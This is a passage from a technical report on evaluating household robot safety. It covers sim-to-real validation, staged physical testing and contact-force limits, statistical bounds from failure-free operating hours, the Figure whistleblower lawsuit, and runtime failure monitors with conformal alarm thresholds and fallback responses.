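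These results are good enough to make simulation useful during development, but the correlations rest on few points. With four policies, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the 0.81 is weak evidence on its own. The difference between Verma and colleagues' correlations of 0.90 and 0.51 is not statistically significant either. They have better evidence that the careful copy reduced the average error in the scores, from 17.5 to 7.0 percentage points. Their employer, Kaedim, makes the careful pipeline and paid for the real trials, although an outside evaluator ran and graded them. The comparison changed shape, physics and scene together, so it does not show how much friction or mass contributed.

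The agreement between simulated and real results depends heavily on the simulator and on what changes in the test. In *A Practical Recipe*, VLA-Arena had a correlation of 0.99 when the instructions changed but only 0.24 when the lighting and image quality did. Jain and colleagues found that nearly all their policies scored 90% to 95% in LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, even though their real performance ranged from poor to good. An openly available video simulator also ranked their policies in clearly the wrong order, so Google DeepMind's result does not show that video simulators are generally reliable.

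Jain and colleagues also had to train the policies briefly on simulated recordings before the scores matched well. *A Practical Recipe* reports a similar benefit, with REALM's correlation rising from 0.79 to 0.88. Both studies warn that too much of this training worsens the agreement. The extra training is a minor inconvenience for a developer choosing between policies, but a bigger problem for an assessor, because the network that passed the simulated tests is not the one that will control the robot.

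A faulty set-up may not show in the results. Verma and colleagues wrote a program that checked nine settings before comparing any runs. It rejected six complete sets of runs in which the virtual camera was at the wrong height, an error that was not visible in the scores.

### Ranking policies and estimating a failure rate

A high correlation between simulated and real success rates helps to rank policies but does not make the simulated rates correct. If three policies succeed in 10%, 20% and 30% of simulated runs and in 70%, 80% and 90% of real ones, the correlation is a perfect 1. Choromanski and colleagues found that Veo ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. This underestimate shouldn't be taken as a safety margin, because a robot can hurt someone while successfully completing its task.

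Policies are also easier to rank when they differ a lot. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports that simulation agreed with the real ranking in eight of nine comparisons, but treats whether the policies differ by more than chance as a separate question.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct the simulator. Each real trial has a simulated twin with the same object and starting position. In one version of the method, the estimate is:

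Real success rate ≈ average of the extra simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose the robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 extra simulated runs. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 84% of the time in simulation and 70% in reality. The correction is −14 points, so the estimated real-world success rate is 66%. The researchers also calculate a confidence interval that stays valid even if the simulator is poor, as long as the paired situations are a random sample of those in which the robot will work.

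Badithela and colleagues needed only 20% to 25% fewer real trials for a similar confidence interval, and in one of their cases the gap was too large for simulation to help. The method helps even less with rare injuries. If none of the 50 pairs contains an injury, the correction is zero and the estimate is the simulator's own. In Verma and colleagues' study, the careful copy was off by 7 percentage points. That would equal 70,000 failures in a million runs, so such a simulator cannot confirm a failure rate of one in a million.

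### Situations the simulator doesn't contain

A simulator contains only what people built into it or what came from its data. If its library has standing and walking children but no blankets, no search will produce a toddler crawling under a blanket. Soft materials such as blankets also need their own physics, which *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) adds to reconstructed scenes.

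Video simulators learn from huge collections of video, so engineers have less to build by hand. Choromanski and colleagues edited camera images to add coloured cloths, soft toys and objects that the policies had never handled, then built the same scenes in reality. The simulator correctly predicted that the policies would have the most trouble when the object to pick up was unfamiliar. Although these situations were new to the policies, the researchers had chosen each of them. The simulated episodes last only eight seconds, and in one of them an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. The generator may produce a convincing video of the wrong outcome when a situation was absent from its training data.

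Supporters of language models reply that the models can propose situations no engineer would think of. Some evidence supports this. Choromanski and colleagues generated table-top scenes with instructions and used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep those with both a hazard and an ambiguity that the robot had to resolve. In one scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the simulated robot touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. In another, it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. When the researchers rebuilt both scenes with props, the real robot did the same. The researchers give examples rather than counts, so their results don't show how many predicted hazards were false or how many real ones the method missed.

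Zheng and colleagues warn that language models also produce objects in unrealistic relationships, impossible conditions and incomplete interactions, so people often have to check the results. At a minute each, checking 10,000 scenarios takes about four weeks of full-time work. Automatic rules can remove a floating cup or a child who overlaps a wall, but a stricter plausibility filter may also reject realistic scenarios, such as a toddler hiding in a kitchen cupboard. If invalid scenarios slip through, engineers may change a robot to fix a failure that could never happen, and thousands of passes in absurd scenes can make the coverage look better than it is.

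Language models are worth using to extend the list of hazards, because one good suggestion can be worth reviewing a hundred bad ones. They are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate, because how often a scene appears in a model's output has little to do with how often it happens in a home. The simulator must also be able to run the proposed scene. For example, testing a robot's response to coffee soaking into a rug requires physical models of liquid and cloth.

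The tester should record what the simulation left out and keep that record next to the results. For the coffee robot, it might list liquids, pets, children who climb, more than two people in the room and friction below 0.2. It might also list every simulated failure that the real machine did not reproduce. For each entry, the maker can plan a hardware test, change the design or narrow the operating domain. Using a sealed flask would address the missing liquid physics more cheaply than building a better simulator. Excluding pets would be harder to enforce, so the robot will need a hardware test with at least a dummy cat.

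## Testing the real robot and counting the evidence

A maker tests the real robot in stages, and people come near it last. Each stage checks assumptions that earlier work relied on, such as the braking time used to calculate a separation distance or the floor friction assumed in a simulator. Published research gives little guidance on the order of these stages. Of the 247 papers on robot testing that Chur and colleagues reviewed, only 26 focus on test levels, which run from single components to the customer's acceptance test.

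### From single parts to customers

The table shows a possible sequence for the household robot that carries coffee.

| Stage | What the testers do | Result that permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Test brakes, sensors, relays and batteries when hot, cold and worn | Every part meets the value assumed in the safety calculations |
| Injected faults | Cut cables, freeze camera images, delay messages, disable a joint | Every fault leads to the planned minimum-risk condition |
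| Stops | Trigger stops at full speed, load and reach, and at the worst point in the stride | The longest stop fits within the separation distance |
| Contact force | Drive the robot into a measuring device | No reading exceeds the limit for that body part |
| Dummies | Run whole tasks around padded dummies, with cold water as the coffee | No harmful contact, fall or spill in a number of runs fixed beforehand |
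| Supervised trials | Let informed adults work near the robot while an attendant holds an emergency stop | No injury, and no stop by the attendant that the robot should have made itself |
| Staged release | Supply a few customers, then more | No serious event, and enough hours near people to justify the next increase |

Chur and colleagues list four elements of a test: the starting state, the input, the expected outcome and the state afterwards. In a test of a frozen camera image, the robot might start at 1.4 m/s, carrying a full mug of coffee. The tester freezes the image, and the robot should stop within a stated distance. Afterwards, the mug should still be full and the robot should stay put until someone acknowledges the fault. If the test left out this last element, a robot that stopped in time but spilled the coffee would pass.

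Before relying on tests with dummies, testers should compare how reliably the robot detects dummies and real people from a safe distance. A network trained on images of people may fail to recognise a foam figure, or may detect it more easily than a real child because the figure stands upright in the open. Until the robot enters family homes, most of the evidence about toddlers has to come from dummies, recordings and calculations.

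In supervised trials, an attendant's intervention can hide the robot's failures. If the attendant presses the stop button just before a collision, the record shows no injury, even though the robot may have been about to cause one. Testers should count that stop as a failure unless a replay shows that the robot would have stopped in time on its own. A second attendant should hold another stop button out of the robot's reach, because the robot could kick the first one out of the attendant's hand.

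Staged release needs a rule for when a new policy can replace the one in use. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) describes a statistical test that, after each batch of recorded runs, calculates an upper bound on the new policy's expected penalty, a number that could represent collisions. The policy goes into use if the bound falls below a fixed limit before the data allowance runs out. Each test has a stated maximum chance of wrongly promoting a policy, but the chance of at least one such error can grow with repeated tests. A maker who accepted 1% per test and tested an unsafe policy every week could have about a 40% chance of promoting at least one within a year.

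### Measuring stops and contact forces

Testers need the longest stop they can provoke, because a boundary based on the average stop would often be too close to the robot. If they test an arm at three speeds, with three loads and at three extensions, they have 27 combinations, and repeating each ten times gives 270 stops. Suppose braking takes 0.5 seconds in the longest stop, instead of the 0.4 assumed for the workbench arm. The separation distance for a walking adult then grows from 1.4 m to about 1.6 m, so the maker has to move the boundary outward or slow the arm.

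Testers measure contact force by driving the robot into a force sensor mounted behind a spring and a soft pad. They choose the spring and pad to imitate a particular body part, such as a 25 N/mm spring for the chest. A pressure-sensitive film on the pad shows whether an edge concentrates the force. ISO published test methods for these measurements in 2023 as ISO/PAS 5672.

The robot should carry its real tool and load when it hits the measuring device, and the contact should happen where the hazard analysis expects it. Testers compare the peak force in the first half second with the limit for impacts, and the force that remains afterward with the lower limit for lasting pressure. A device bolted to a table represents a clamped person. To represent someone who is free to recoil, testers have to mount the device on a sliding carriage or correct the reading.

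Suppose the force measured at the chest peaks at 310 N and settles at 120 N. The lasting force is within its 140 N limit, but the peak exceeds the 280 N limit for impacts. In the simple contact model, force rises in proportion to speed, so slowing the arm by 10% should bring the peak to 279 N, which leaves almost no margin. Because the arm's collision detection may respond differently at the new speed, the testers still have to repeat the measurement, and a pass applies only to adults.

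### The allegations against Figure

Impact testing is part of a lawsuit against the humanoid robot maker Figure. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, filed the complaint on 21 November 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Figure denies his allegations.

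Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes from Gruendel's complaint, which alleges that in impact tests in July 2025 the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced forces twenty times the threshold of pain. By his calculation, this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He alleges that he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, who did not respond, and that he then urged the chief engineer to keep staff away from the robots.

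Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator door, narrowly missing an employee, and that Figure had no system for tracking near misses. According to the complaint, the company first supported his work on an emergency stop but later largely abandoned it. Figure dismissed him in September 2025. He alleges retaliation and points to a pay rise he received shortly after the tests.

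A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel wants damages and a jury trial. News coverage up to early October 2026 contains no mention of a ruling, settlement or trial date.

Even if no one disputed the measurement, an assessor would need more detail than the press reports contain. Twenty times the 130 N limit for the forehead is 2,600 N, but twenty times the chest's impact limit is 5,600 N, so the assessor would need to know which body part the device represented. They would also need to know how stiff the device was, how fast the robot was moving, and whether a reliable speed limit would have prevented that movement in normal use. Without such a limit, the assessor would have to assume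 that the robot could strike someone that hard.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a robot causes harmful events at a constant average rate λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, the tester looks for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, and it means that a robot with 1,000 clean hours could still cause an event about every 333 hours. For n clean, separate trials, the formula used earlier for simulated walking robots gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Physical AI* reports bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

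The 12 successful stops at the Siemens cell are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. To show that a stop fails less than 1% of the time, testers would need 299 successes in a row. Testing a cut cable in a simple relay circuit takes fewer repeats, because engineers can also work out from the circuit what must happen. With a walking robot, the result can depend on where each foot was.

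*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports no collisions in 18 runs of a real robot with a safety filter. With the filter off, the collision rate was 27.8%. The robot completed 61.1% of its tasks in both conditions. This suggests that the filter prevented collisions without reducing task completion. But 18 runs without a collision cannot alone rule out a collision rate of 15%.

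If events occur, the bound rises to about 4.7/n after one and 7.8/n after three. Suppose an attendant had to stop a robot three times in 200 hours of supervised trials. Nobody was hurt, but without the attendant the robot might have caused a collision as often as every 26 hours.

The tester has to fix n before testing starts. *Physical AI* points out that these bounds do not account for stopping when the results look good. If n were not fixed, a team could discard each count that ends in a failure, make a small repair and publish the first long run without failures.

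### Digit's 65,000 hours

Claims Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg story says Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours but does not explain how the hours were counted. The total presumably comes from Agility, though the company's safety history, *Built for the Real World*, does not include it. Infocity, a Russian-language technology site, adds that the robots worked those hours in warehouses and factories across North America.

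If no relevant event occurred in that time, the upper bound is 3/65,000, or about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ events per hour. That is one event in about 22,000 hours, or three years for a robot working 20 hours a day. None of these accounts states that no such event occurred, and whether one did depends on what counts as an event, for example whether a fall with nobody nearby does.

Demonstrating a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the least demanding end of PL d, would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day would need 300 days. eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* reports that some customers want a single robot to cover three shifts, so 20-hour days are plausible. The calculation holds only under three conditions.

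The software and hardware must stay constant. Digit 5 has new legs, new sensors and a new system for detecting people, so earlier models' working hours do not count directly towards its record. Even changing how often the controller updates its commands alters the system under test, according to *Physical AI*.

The hours must also be independent. Agility's robots work at nine customer sites, and thousands of hours on the same floor provide little information about other floors. Suppose a certain kind of polished floor makes Digit fall, and none of the nine sites has that kind. Even if the sites were a random sample, up to 28% of all sites could have such a floor. A software fault could also affect all 500 robots on the same day.

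Finally, the hours must come from the operating domain that the claim covers. Agility Robotics kept its earlier Digit robots behind barriers. If the barriers worked, those robots spent almost no time within reach of a person, so the rule of three gives no useful bound on injuries to people beside them. The hours could still show how often a robot falls, if someone recorded the falls.

Even in a shared aisle, a robot's working hours overstate its exposure to people. If someone is within 2 m for one minute of each hour, 65,000 working hours include only about 1,100 hours near people. With no incidents in that time, the upper limit on the incident rate would be about 2.8 × 10⁻³ per hour near people. Agility expects that robots in shops and homes will need far more advanced technology and more evidence of safety than those in restricted workplaces.

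### Why counting runs out

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. Under the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a common target in aviation, would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one machine. They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of the program and engineers multiply the versions' failure rates. Multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing that would take about as much evidence as measuring the combined rate.

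Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking what a clean record predicts. If the tester starts with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, the chance of a further t clean hours after n clean hours is:

n / (n + t)

A robot that had run for 65,000 hours without an event would then have an even chance of running another 65,000 without one, but only about a 2% chance of reaching 3 million. A maker who relied on counting alone would therefore have to release a robot that would probably hurt someone before the count was complete.

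Household and factory robots need less extreme reliability than aircraft, and there may be many more of them. PL d allows at most one failure in a million hours, and a fleet of 10,000 home robots working four hours a day would take 75 days to accumulate the 3 million hours needed to test that limit. Counting failures is therefore useful for checking a safety claim after release, but it does not help much with the decision to release, because 10,000 families would already have the robot.

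### Prior evidence and near misses

One reply to the 1993 argument is that testers usually have some evidence before they begin. A proof of the stop logic, known failure rates for relays and experience with a similar robot all give them reason to think some faults are less likely. Suppose reviewers put the chance of a certain software fault at 10%. If that fault would cause an event every 10,000 hours, 65,000 hours of testing without an event reduce the chance that it is present to less than 0.02%. If it would cause one only every million hours, the chance falls only to 9.4%. For rare faults, the conclusion still depends almost entirely on the reviewers' first estimate. Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that making a strong claim after modest testing requires strong prior beliefs.

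Near misses provide more data because they happen more often than injuries. Suppose robots stop too late 30 times in 65,000 hours, and one late stop in 1,000 hurts somebody. The estimated injury rate is then 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, far below any limit we could establish from the same hours using the rule of three. But nobody can measure the one-in-1,000 figure without waiting for injuries, and if the true figure is one in 50, the injury rate is 20 times higher. Some accidents also happen without the kind of near miss the company records. For example, a robot that has never stopped too late could still sit down on a toddler.

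Near misses are most useful for finding faults to fix. A change in their number can also show that a site has become more dangerous, or that a new software version is more dangerous than the last, even when the ratio of near misses to injuries is unknown.

### Using simulators to set the bets

Statistical methods can also combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. Badithela and colleagues pair each real trial with a simulation of the same trial, which is hard when a test involves a moving person or a spilled drink. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, avoid this pairing by using simulators only to choose bets on the real results.

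Suppose testers want to reject the claim that a robot collides in 20% of its runs. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim at odds that would be fair if it were true. The simulators predict a collision rate of about 5%, so the bettor bets on safe runs. The money grows by 20% after each safe run and shrinks by 80% after each collision. If the claim is true, the bettor breaks even on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in 20. After 17 safe runs in a row, the bettor has 22 units, so the testers can reject the claim with 95% confidence.

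The method repeats this for every possible collision rate, and the rates it does not rule out form the confidence interval. Testers may check the result after every run and stop at any time, which is not allowed under the ordinary rule of three. This flexibility requires 17 safe runs here instead of 14.

Chen and Weng use several simulators and give more weight to those whose predictions match the real results. Only real trials change the bettor's money, so a bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wider interval but can't make the 95% guarantee false. An earlier method they discuss requires testers to assume a limit on the sim-to-real gap, and its guarantee fails if the gap is larger than that.

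They tested the method on artificial data and on real robots, by replaying the results of standardised tests and by evaluating robots as they ran. The intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of older methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials. This could save many days of testing for a maker who wants to know a robot's average success rate or tracking error.

The betting method needs at least as many safe runs as the rule of three. To test a claimed event rate μ, the boldest possible bet multiplies the bettor's money by 1/(1 − μ) after each safe run and loses it all at the first event. A bettor who starts with one unit has 1/(1 − μ)ⁿ units after n safe runs. This reaches 20 when (1 − μ)ⁿ = 0.05, the same condition that gives 3/n for a small μ. Even with perfect simulators, the method would need about 3 million injury-free hours beside people to show a rate of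 one injury per million hours.

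## Detecting unfamiliar situations and responding to them

No test programme covers everything a household robot will meet, so the robot needs a way to detect trouble while it works. A runtime monitor is software that checks for signs of failure or unfamiliar conditions and raises an alarm. An alarm helps only if it comes early enough and the robot or a person then makes the situation safer.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar situation

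| What has changed | Household example | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The usual mug stands on a new, boldly patterned tablecloth | A comparison of the camera image with the training images |
| Object | A guest has left a glass teapot among the mugs | The same comparison, or a vision-language model that recognises teapots |
| Physics | The usual mug is full to the brim, or someone has waxed the floor | Force sensors in the wrist, motor currents, or a comparison of predicted and actual movement |
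| Meaning of the instruction | The owner asks the robot to shut the balcony door, as on every evening, but the toddler is still outside | A vision-language model that considers the scene and the instruction together |

A new tablecloth is usually harmless, and a depth sensor, which measures shape instead of colour, would give nearly the same readings as before. A glass teapot is harder to deal with, partly because many depth sensors work badly on glass. A change in physical properties, such as weight, may not show in the camera image at all. The robot can measure the extra weight of an overfull mug only after lifting it, so it should lift the mug a centimetre and check the weight before carrying it.

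In the balcony example, every sensor reading may be normal and the robot may shut the door correctly. Most monitors for learned policies are trained on runs that people have labelled as task successes or failures, and this run would count as a success. A monitor can catch such a case only if people have specified what counts as harm as well as what counts as failure.

### How the monitors work

The simplest monitors turn each camera image into a list of numbers that describes its content, and raise an alarm if that list is far from all those stored from the training data. These monitors can raise false alarms because unfamiliar situations are often safe. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, had two simulated robots close boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The robots succeeded in 41% of attempts, but three distance-based monitors raised an alarm in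 every successful run. With familiar boxes, the same monitors raised no alarm in 95% to 98% of successful runs.

Other monitors measure disagreement. An engineer can train several networks on the same data and compare their outputs, which tend to differ more on unfamiliar inputs. Agia and colleagues instead compare a policy's successive plans. A policy that plans 16 movements, carries out 8 and plans again has two plans for the next 8. Because a policy may reasonably pass an obstacle on either side, the monitor samples many versions of each plan and measures how much the two sets differ. It adds up these differences over the run and raises an alarm if the total is too high. In the box task, this caught 93% to 99% of failures, depending on how the researchers measured the difference, with false alarms in 4% to 11% of successful runs.

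A robot can also fail without hesitating, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. In tests where most failures were of this kind, comparing plans caught only 44% of them. The researchers added a second monitor that checks progress. A vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, receives the video so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is still on course. The combined monitor, called Sentinel, caught 93% of these failures, but the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable when a robot has stalled but too slow to stop it from hitting a child. Newer models may be faster.

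On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel flagged all ten failed runs, on average 9.6 seconds after they began, and one of ten successful runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% and the false-alarm rate as high as 39%. The researchers note that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and is not designed to predict them.

Learned failure prediction is meant to warn earlier. *SAFE* (2025) uses the activations in the last layer of a vision-language-action policy. When the policy is failing, these activations tend to fall in the same region whatever the task, so a small network can be trained to convert them into a failure score. Computing the score takes under a millisecond. In simulation, the simpler version of SAFE scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 81% of the time on tasks from its training and 78% on new tasks, compared with 50% for guessing.

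*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses only camera images and the movements the policy proposes. One network scores the current image. A second predicts, in compressed form, what the cameras will show after the next movements, and scores that prediction before the robot moves. Either score can trigger the alarm. The researchers compared ReAP with SAFE on ten long tasks from the simulated benchmark LIBERO, using two policies, OpenVLA and π0. The table gives averages over five threshold settings.

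| Monitor | Policy | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | OpenVLA | 81% | 27% | 8% of the run before the failure began |
| ReAP | π0 | 78% | 5% | 4.5% of the run before |
| SAFE | OpenVLA | 49% | 12% | 5% of the run after |
| SAFE | π0 | 84% | 11% | 2% of the run after |

The false-alarm rates follow from the detection rates and balanced accuracies that Liu and colleagues report. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs with no alarm. A failed run lasted 535 frames, so ReAP's 8% is about 43 frames, or two seconds at 20 frames a second, which would be enough to stop an arm. But the timing leaves out failures the monitor missed, and a language model marked when each failure began. ReAP's own developers also made the comparison and changed SAFE's training labels, though they report that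 the change helped SAFE. On three tasks missing from the training data, ReAP's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was 68%, compared with 77% in the main test.

Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP on a real two-armed robot, where its balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. The system recorded each alarm without intervening. This made the comparison with other monitors fair, but the tests could not show whether acting on an alarm would have prevented damage.

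### Choosing the alarm threshold

All these monitors except the vision-language model produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Conformal calibration sets this threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate, α. For α = 5%, the steps might be:

1. Record 99 successful runs under the conditions in which the robot will work.
2. Note the highest score in each run, because crossing the threshold once is enough to trigger an alarm.
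3. Sort the 99 values from lowest to highest.
4. Use the value in place (99 + 1) × (1 − α) = 95 as the threshold.

If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This limit holds for any monitor and any pattern of scores. SAFE refines the method with a threshold that changes during the run, because even successful runs have stages with higher scores.

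The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it and miss nearly every failure. Agia and colleagues note that a guarantee on detecting failures would also require failed runs for calibration.

Even for false alarms, the 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. A single set of 99 runs will typically give a true rate between 2% and 10%. The false alarms may also cluster. If they all happen after dark, when a tenth of the runs take place, the robot raises a false alarm in half of those runs. The lowest rate the method can guarantee rises as the calibration set shrinks, and with ten runs it is one in eleven, or 9%. Agia and colleagues set the chair-pushing robot's threshold at the 95th percentile of ten runs, so that threshold cannot guarantee a 5% rate.

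When monitors are combined, their permitted false-alarm rates add up. In one of ReAP's tests with OpenVLA, the researchers calibrated each of the two networks for a false-alarm rate of 15%. One network raised false alarms in 17% of successful runs and the other in 19%. Combined, they raised false alarms in 28%.

### When the home no longer resembles the calibration data

The ranking argument assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, so its score is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. Suppose the calibrated threshold is 0.60 and a new kitchen lamp then raises every score by 0.15. Every successful run that would have scored above 0.45 now triggers an alarm. If 30 of the 99 calibration runs scored above 0.45, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 30%.

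A change that lowers the scores is more dangerous, because the monitor then raises fewer alarms and stops catching failures. The owner would probably mistake the drop in alarms for good performance.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such changes on a real robot arm. They calibrated SAFE on ordinary runs, then tested it with new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With π0, SAFE scored 0.41, while a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.73. The comparison favors a constant alarm because well over half of the runs failed, but it still shows that the calibrated monitor was of little use in changed conditions.

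The researchers then added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. This raised the score to 0.54, still below that of the constant alarm. With another policy, π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the constant alarm. Preparing for likely changes helps, but Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that it does not restore the formal guarantee, and that detection may still get worse when the robot meets a change they did not include.

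Adaptive conformal methods adjust the threshold as results come in. In the version that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, the monitor updates its working value of α after each successful run:

α_new = α_old + γ (α_target − e)

Here e is 1 if the run triggered a false alarm and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the size of each adjustment. With a target of 5% and γ at 0.01, a false alarm lowers α by 0.0095, which makes the monitor less sensitive, and a run without one raises α by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one successful run in 20 triggers a false alarm.

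This recovers the long-run average, however conditions change. With these settings, the average rate over T runs is within 96/T of the target, so the method guarantees an error of less than one percentage point only after about 10,000 runs. A robot doing ten tasks a day would need almost three years to complete that many, though in practice the rate usually settles sooner. The method offers no protection on the first evening with the new lamp, and it still places no limit on missed failures. It also requires a record of which alarms were false, but if the robot stops at every alarm, nobody finds out how the run would have ended.

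### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose a home robot fails in a harmful way in 5 of 1,000 tasks. Its monitor catches 90% of these failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful tasks, which would be a good result compared with the studies above. Over the 1,000 tasks, the monitor raises 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 real alarms and 0.05 × 995 ≈ 50 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because the robots in them fail so often. In ReAP's test with OpenVLA at the 15% setting, half of the runs failed, and 62 of the 83 alarms were real. In the home described above, the same monitor would raise about 283 alarms in 1,000 tasks, of which four would be real.

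Cutting the monitor's false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share of alarms that are real from 8% to 47%. Catching every failure would raise it only to 9%.

At ten tasks a day, the owner gets an alarm roughly every other day and a real one about every three weeks. After checking on the robot eleven times for nothing, the owner has good reason to expect another false alarm. Hospital staff call this problem alarm fatigue. The owner may respond more slowly, approve every warning without reading it, or switch the monitor off. Ignoring half of the alarms at random cuts the effective detection rate from 90% to 45%. A monitor that caught only 70% of failures would protect the family better if it gave so few false alarms that the owner took each alarm seriously.

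How disruptive a false alarm is depends on the response, so one monitor can use several thresholds. ReAP's two networks could be used this way. With π0 at the 15% setting, at least one network raised an alarm in 85% of failed runs and 3% of successful ones. Both did so in 63% of failed runs and 1% of successful ones. A designer could have the robot slow down when either network raises an alarm and call a person only when both do. In the home above, about 22% of those calls would be for real failures. The robot still needs its safety filter and stop function for failures the monitor misses, since no monitor described here is reliable enough to replace them.

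### Choosing a response

Zheng and colleagues list several fallbacks, including reducing autonomy, restricting the working area, asking a human for help and switching to a more conservative controller, but do not compare them. For a home robot, the main options differ in how much time they need and the assumptions they depend on.

| Response | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The cause is unclear and the alarm may be false | The robot may already be holding or pressing on something dangerous |
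| Ask someone nearby | A person knows what the sensors cannot show | Nobody answers, or somebody says yes out of habit |
| Hand over to a remote operator | The robot can wait safely | Delay, a lost connection, a limited view |
| Retreat | The robot has just come from a clear space | A child may have followed it |
| Stop | The robot and its load are stable | The robot, its load and anyone it holds stay where they are |

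The robot should usually slow down first, because a false alarm then wastes little time. If it slows for ten seconds at each of the 54 alarms, it loses nine minutes in 1,000 tasks. Asking the owner is the best response to the balcony door, since the owner can look outside. The robot has to name the problem when it asks, because an owner who is asked only whether to continue will probably say yes.

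Retreating can look safer than it is. The San Francisco robotaxi was pulling over when it dragged a pedestrian. Yang and colleagues report that its operator paid a multi-million-dollar settlement.

Remote takeover is useful because a person can understand scenes that the policy cannot handle, but a remote operator cannot react in time to prevent a collision. Suppose the video arrives 0.3 seconds late, the operator needs 0.8 seconds to react and the command takes another 0.1 seconds. In those 1.2 seconds, a robot walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.7 m and a running toddler covers 3.6 m. These figures assume that the operator is already watching. An operator who must first put on a headset and work out what is happening may need half a minute, so the robot has to reach a safe state by itself before handing over.

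1X did not design NEO's bookable remote sessions for emergencies. According to SMARTmania, the owner also has to let the operator in by voice or phone when the session starts. This protects the family's privacy but prevents an operator from stepping in while the owner is asleep or in the shower. A maker could allow emergency access without permission, but every false alarm would then let a stranger look into the home.

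If the connection drops during a takeover, a timer on the robot should start a local response after a fraction of a second without a valid message. The timer must allow for ordinary gaps in a home's wireless network, or it will cause more false alarms. The robot should not simply return control to the learned policy, because trouble with that policy prompted the call.

Staffing is a further limit. If 10,000 robots do ten tasks a day and each alarm takes an operator five minutes, 54 alarms per 1,000 tasks would require about 450 hours of work a day. This would occupy 56 operators on eight-hour shifts, who would spend 92% of their time on false alarms. The operators would also need a plan for when a faulty software update makes thousands of robots raise alarms at once.

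### When stopping is the wrong response

If a care robot's monitor raises an alarm while the robot is helping an elderly man out of a chair, the best response is usually to lower him back onto the seat, provided the chair has not moved. A robot that freezes leaves him half standing, with his weight on its arms and his legs tiring, and one that loses power may drop him. However, with six lifts a day and a 5% false-alarm rate, the robot would needlessly put him back about twice a week, and he might well ask someone to turn the monitor off.

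Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* warns that the stop from the safe-stoppability research, which lowers the humanoid's arms to its sides, can be risky if the robot is holding something or has people around it. A robot holding a pan of boiling water would lower it to a toddler's height and might spill it on the way. Holding the pan still is better for a few seconds, but the motors heat up and the child may come closer. Putting the pan on the back of the hob and switching off the heat would be best, if the robot can still find the hob.

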